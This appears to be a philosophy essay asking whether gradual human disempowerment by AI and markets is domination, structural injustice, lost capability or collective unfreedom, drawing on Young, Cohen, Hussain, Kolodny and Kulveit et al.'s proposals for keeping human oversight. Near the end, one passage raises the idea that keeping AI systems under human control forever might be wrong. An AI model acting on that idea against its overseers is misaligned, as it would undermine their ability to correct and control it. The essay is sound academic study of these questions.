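*Up Close and Personal* argues that even if the market determined every economic decision, the owner could still harass his workers or punish them for their politics, because doing so would hardly affect his profits. It also argues that the market seldom determines even the economic decisions. On Olsaretti's account, a choice is involuntary only if all the alternatives are unacceptable, and making less money is not unacceptable in the way that being shot by a highwayman is.

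Both answers are persuasive about most employers, but they have limits. An owner can harass his workers only while he employs them, so he loses this power when he replaces them with machines. And some owners might be ruined if they kept their workers. The paper itself says that if a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner, the guard does not dominate the prisoner, because the will behind the imprisonment is the kidnapper's. If competition forces an owner to replace her staff, there is no one like the kidnapper whose will is behind the replacement.

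Suppose 200 insurers compete so closely that any of them would fail if it kept even one clerk. Millions of small savers own their shares. A dozen companies sell them software at cost, and an insurer can switch between suppliers in a day. No government can tax the software without losing its insurers to neighbouring countries. A clerk who loses her job lives on a benefit set by a fixed formula, which no official can alter and her government cannot afford to raise. Her vote no longer makes any difference to how she lives. Nobody can restore what she has lost or take away at will what she still has.

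The strict republican's reply does not apply to this case, because many unrelated choices removed the clerk's options and no agent gained power over her as a result. AI systems could produce a similar outcome even if people no longer made the choices. In two footnotes, Bales allows that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any system aiming to, but he does not pursue the possibility.

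Real competition is rarely so tight. Firms usually have some room to choose, and somebody usually decides who gets a benefit. If Davidson is right that a few people would probably keep their influence, the reply will cover much of what is likely to happen. But its verdict can depend on something that makes little difference to the people who have lost most. If one of the software companies quietly bought the other eleven and could then force any government to cut off the clerk's benefit, she would have a master from that day, though her income and options might be unchanged. Asked what had gone wrong in her life, she would probably still mention losing her job first.

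## If it is not domination, what kind of wrong is it?

A clerk who loses her job to software may have a serious complaint even if no one dominates her. How she describes that complaint affects what she can ask for and whom she can ask.

### Losing the ability to do things

Put most simply, she can do less than before. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would call this a loss of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something. Capabilities depend on more than money. Suppose the town gives each of the 100 bus passengers who cannot drive £30 a week for taxis. If none of the taxis can carry a wheelchair, passengers who use wheelchairs will still be stuck at home.

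This approach is good at measuring how much people have lost, partly because it ignores the cause. For the same reason, it treats the end of the bus service like a landslide that blocks the road, although people made the rule that ended the service and could have changed it.

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to take part effectively in political decisions, so citizens whose government ignored them would have lost a capability even if they stayed rich. Nussbaum expects governments to secure the capabilities on her list, which is a problem if the government is ignoring its citizens.

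### Sandy's search for a flat

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes a sales clerk called Sandy, who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy has two children and spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job at a suburban shopping mall, so she looks for a flat closer to work. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings into a car and settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job. Then she learns that she must pay a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, so she may soon be homeless.

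Nobody in the story has cheated Sandy or broken the law. Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice rather than bad luck, because a shortage of cheap housing is a predictable result of how people build, lend, regulate and buy. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives a further reason: other people benefit from the practices that led to her predicament.

Young calls this structural injustice, meaning harm that results from processes in which many people take part, usually without being able to trace what their own actions contributed. Sandy takes part too, since she wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people think them safer and more comfortable, and that shared preference raises suburban rents and draws money away from the city. Young borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finality" for a collective result that nobody intends and may even defeat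 the purposes of the people who produce it. The bus line is a small example, since the drivers left to save £3 a week and ended up £2 worse off.

The idea of structural injustice therefore fits the bus line closely, but only if the passengers' loss is unjust. Young says that she will assume Sandy suffers an injustice rather than defend the claim at length. When a cinema closes because most of its customers now watch films at home, the few remaining regulars lose out in much the same way, but it would be odd to call their loss an injustice. Calling the bus passengers' loss unjust requires a further premise, such as that nobody in a town that can afford transport should be unable to reach a doctor.

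Calling gradual disempowerment a structural injustice doesn't rule out domination. Young holds that just institutions minimise the threat of domination and support everyone's opportunities to develop and use their capacities. A strict republican could agree that people's loss of influence was a structural injustice and add that it exposed them to new masters. By Young's standard, a future in which everybody lost influence could also be unjust, because the standard does not require that anyone else gain. She developed these ideas in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*. A review essay, *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, welcomes the book's emphasis on severe hardships that are hard to trace to intentional wrongdoing.

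### The locked room

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), G. A. Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them can pick up the key, open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person out before it shuts for good. Nobody has tried yet. Each of the ten is free to leave, since anyone who tried would succeed, but only as long as none of the others has left. Cohen calls the ten collectively unfree because they cannot all leave.

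Cohen was answering people who denied that workers are forced to sell their labour, on the grounds that any worker could save up and open a shop. He replied that even if each worker could do this, there are not enough openings for all of them. The same answer applies to people who tell redundant clerks to retrain. If software replaces 1,000 clerks and leaves 50 jobs supervising it, any one clerk might get such a job, but 950 will not.

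In the bus case, the idea applies most directly to the people who can drive. Any of them can switch to a car and still have a bus to fall back on, but at most 400 of the 900 can do so together. The people who cannot drive have almost the opposite problem from the prisoners. Once the service ends, no passenger can bring it back alone, but 600 people could do so together, so the townspeople need a way to coordinate rather than the wider door that the prisoners need.

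Not every collective unfreedom matters. For example, the runners in a race cannot all win, but giving only one prize wrongs nobody. Cohen's idea must therefore be combined with a separate account of which opportunities people should have. Hindriks also objects that only a group organised to make decisions can be free or unfree. One can avoid this objection by restating Cohen's point about the clerks as the claim that each clerk's chance depends on most of the others failing to take theirs.

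### A market that answers to nobody

In *Living with the Invisible Hand*, published in 2023 after his death, the philosopher Waheed Hussain argued that the market governs people by directing what they make, buy and do, in some respects as a government does. If a ministry ordered 1,000 clerks to leave their desks and find other work, they would demand its reasons, and in a democracy they could vote against the politicians responsible. If they lose their jobs to cheaper software instead, they have nobody to ask for reasons. Hussain objected that people cannot hold this kind of direction to account.

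Unlike Roberts's reading of Marx, the complaint does not depend on anyone being too poor to refuse. A driver can easily afford to turn down £3 a week. If she takes it, she is responding sensibly to an incentive, but the town never gets to decide whether it wants a bus. Jaarte, citing Hussain, allows that people may have reason to object to market pressure even if it damages nobody's standing.

A republican could object that prices cannot govern, because governing requires a will. Hussain's defenders can reply that people maintain markets through laws, and so may reasonably demand a say in where those markets lead them, even if markets have no will. Hussain favoured giving bodies such as unions and trade associations a part in shaping economic life.

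His argument covers the economic side of gradual disempowerment much better than the rest of it. A general who lets software choose targets because an enemy does the same is not responding to a price, and neither is a teenager who comes to prefer an AI companion to her friends.

### Inferiority and quasi-domination

Kolodny thinks that people have a claim not to be inferior to others. According to Pettit, who disagrees with him about how this relates to domination, Kolodny recognises three kinds of inferiority: being under another person's power, having less power than another person over third parties, and receiving less regard for no good reason. Such a difference becomes subordination only if it affects how the people treat or see each other, for instance because the stronger person welcomes it or the weaker one submits. It is less objectionable if it is brief, easy to escape or confined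 to one part of life.

The drivers on the bus line hardly subordinate anyone, since most of them never think about the people left at the stop. That could change if the town came to see people without cars as failures and the drivers enjoyed the comparison.

Kolodny's view helps with people in gradual disempowerment whose situation is hard to classify under the standard republican theory. For example, an owner of AI companies might be able to influence ministers but have no power to interfere with a particular clerk. If the clerk has to defer to people like the owner, Kolodny could object to the owner's greater influence over third parties, provided that the owner and the clerk have a real relationship.

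But on this view, only natural persons can be anyone's superior. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body, so the clerk cannot be inferior to a company or a state, and presumably not to an AI system either. If the last human owners lost their influence, nobody would be left to subordinate her. As Pettit describes the view, the owners could also stop subordinating people by neither using nor endorsing their power. Republicans think a master who holds back in this way still has the same power.

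Kolodny and Pettit both start from slavery and caste. Jake Zuehl observes, in a remark Pettit quotes, that so much is wrong in these cases that their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined". A slave has fewer options, a lower rank and a master, so it is hard to tell which of these explains our reaction. Unplanned losses of options are more useful for comparing the theories, because people can lose options without acquiring a superior or a master.

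Another possibility is to call the loss "quasi-domination", a term Jaarte takes from the political theorist Stuart White. Jaarte offers it to readers who doubt that a crowd without a plan can dominate anyone. They can treat the crowd's power as a distinct wrong that is objectionable for the same reasons as domination, above all because it damages its victims' standing as equals. White agrees that the reasons are much the same.

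The term fits investors who threaten to leave if a government taxes them. It is less useful for the bus passengers or the redundant clerk, because it is unclear whether they have suffered that damage to their standing at all, and a new name cannot resolve that question.

### What depends on the name

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people will agree that laws and norms can be unjust, but it is a further question whether their critics also need the concept of domination. The question matters partly because calling a law or norm unjust supports a different first response from calling it domination.

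| Description of the loss | What the bus passengers could ask for | What people facing gradual disempowerment could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | A say over anyone who can end the service at will | Checks on governments and companies that hold power |
| Lost capabilities | Taxis they can afford and use | Incomes and services, paid for by taxing AI |
| Structural injustice | A change in the rule of 600 | Reform of the institutions that reward replacing people |
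| Collective unfreedom | A fair way to share the 400 places for drivers | Enough openings for everyone, not just a few |
| Unaccountable markets | A public decision about whether to keep the bus | A say for citizens and workers in how firms adopt AI |
| Subordination | Equal regard for people without cars | Limits on the influence of the richest owners |

These remedies can conflict. Taxi money for the people who cannot drive would cost the town £3,000 a week and still leave every driver £2 a week worse off. The travel passes that could have kept 500 drivers on the bus would have cost half as much. If the town considers only lost capabilities, it may compensate people for a loss that it could have prevented more cheaply by coordinating the drivers.

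Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose four kinds of response in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the full version of their argument. Governments and researchers would measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation. They would strengthen human influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that bargain faithfully on people's behalf. Finally, researchers would study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human interests, a problem Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet understands well.

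Only some of these proposals protect people from a dominating power. Human oversight of an automated benefits office protects claimants from officials, so republicans have a direct reason to support it. A tool that helps rival states negotiate a common limit on AI would be useful even if none of them dominated anyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits will probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the more people gain by evading it. Limits also work poorly unless many countries adopt them, so a solution has to include coordination between countries as well as protections for citizens against their own government.

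If a state compensates people by taxing AI and using the money to support everyone, it solves one problem by making them depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and add that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens. Even if the original loss was not domination, republican checks are therefore still needed on whoever provides the compensation.

### Who should act

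Kulveit and colleagues describe many things that people could do, but say less about who is responsible for doing them. On Young's account, people are responsible for changing a harmful process because they take part in it, whether or not they are to blame. She calls this political responsibility and distinguishes it from liability, which is assigned to those who caused a past harm. People carry out their political responsibility by organising with others, and they have some freedom to decide how.

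Victims share this responsibility. The passengers who cannot drive should help to organise a campaign for the bus, and may be the best people to lead it, because they have most at stake and know which journeys matter. Young does not mean to blame victims by asking them to help put things right, though the same request would sound like blame in a court deciding who was liable. She also thinks that accusing people of causing a general housing shortage tends to make them defensive and to divide those who need to cooperate.

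A natural objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that serious and widespread violations of basic rights take priority, and that responsibilities vary with people's connection to an injustice, power, privilege and interest in change. In gradual disempowerment, a leading AI company has power over the process, its shareholders gain from it, and displaced clerks have a strong interest in changing it.

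In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Nussbaum argued that if responsibility only looks forward, people who ignore it for years never become guilty of anything. She thought that someone who should have acted, and did not, is eventually to blame. Her correction matters for a slow process with public warnings. A government that has ignored such warnings for ten years should have to answer for those years as well as do better in the future.

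Young reserves ordinary blame for specific wrongs. She would punish banks that refuse to lend in poor neighbourhoods, even though the wider shortage of housing has no single culprit. A company that lied to legislators about what its AI systems could do would likewise deserve blame for lying, no matter who else was responsible for people's wider loss of influence.

### What if people fare well?

Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment would be a wrong at all. The landed aristocracy lost much of its influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. Many aristocrats continued to live comfortably, and most other people eventually lived better. Humans in a rich AI economy might similarly live well on their property, as many retired people do, while the law protects them from far stronger systems. If AI systems can fare well or badly, it might also be wrong to keep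 them under human control forever, as it would be wrong for parents to run their adult children's lives.

The comparison with the aristocracy can also support the opposite conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who uses the English aristocracy's decline to argue that owning capital does not preserve people's power when technology changes quickly. If owning capital does not preserve their power, it may not preserve their comfort for long either.

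Kulveit and colleagues also think that something would be lost even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct economic resources towards ends of their own choosing. They call this an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could agree that people would lose this control but deny that it matters.

Republicans can explain why losing options might matter. If people prospered only because a few owners, or AI systems capable of acting as agents, chose to let them, they would have what Pettit calls latitude, but not liberty. The aristocrats are a poor comparison because they still had the law's protection, and much of what they lost was power over other people, which republicans are glad to see them lose.

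Republicans don't have to object to sharing influence either. When women won the vote, each man's share of the electorate fell by about half, but nobody came to dominate him. If AI systems were persons, sharing political control with them on equal terms might be no more objectionable, as long as humans kept enough control to protect themselves. Republicans would then have to ask whether humans dominated AI systems. Pettit accepts that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, so he would have to widen that category or reject the question.

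The republican answer depends on someone being able to withdraw the good life that people enjoy. Suppose the redundant clerk's benefit were generous and followed a formula that no person or AI system could change. She would then have latitude without needing anyone's permission. Someone who cares only about welfare would see nothing wrong, but Young and Hussain could still object that she had no say in how her society developed.

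As an individual, she never had much say, since one vote among millions almost never decides anything. But she and other voters could once have changed their government by acting together, and now they could not do so even if they all agreed.
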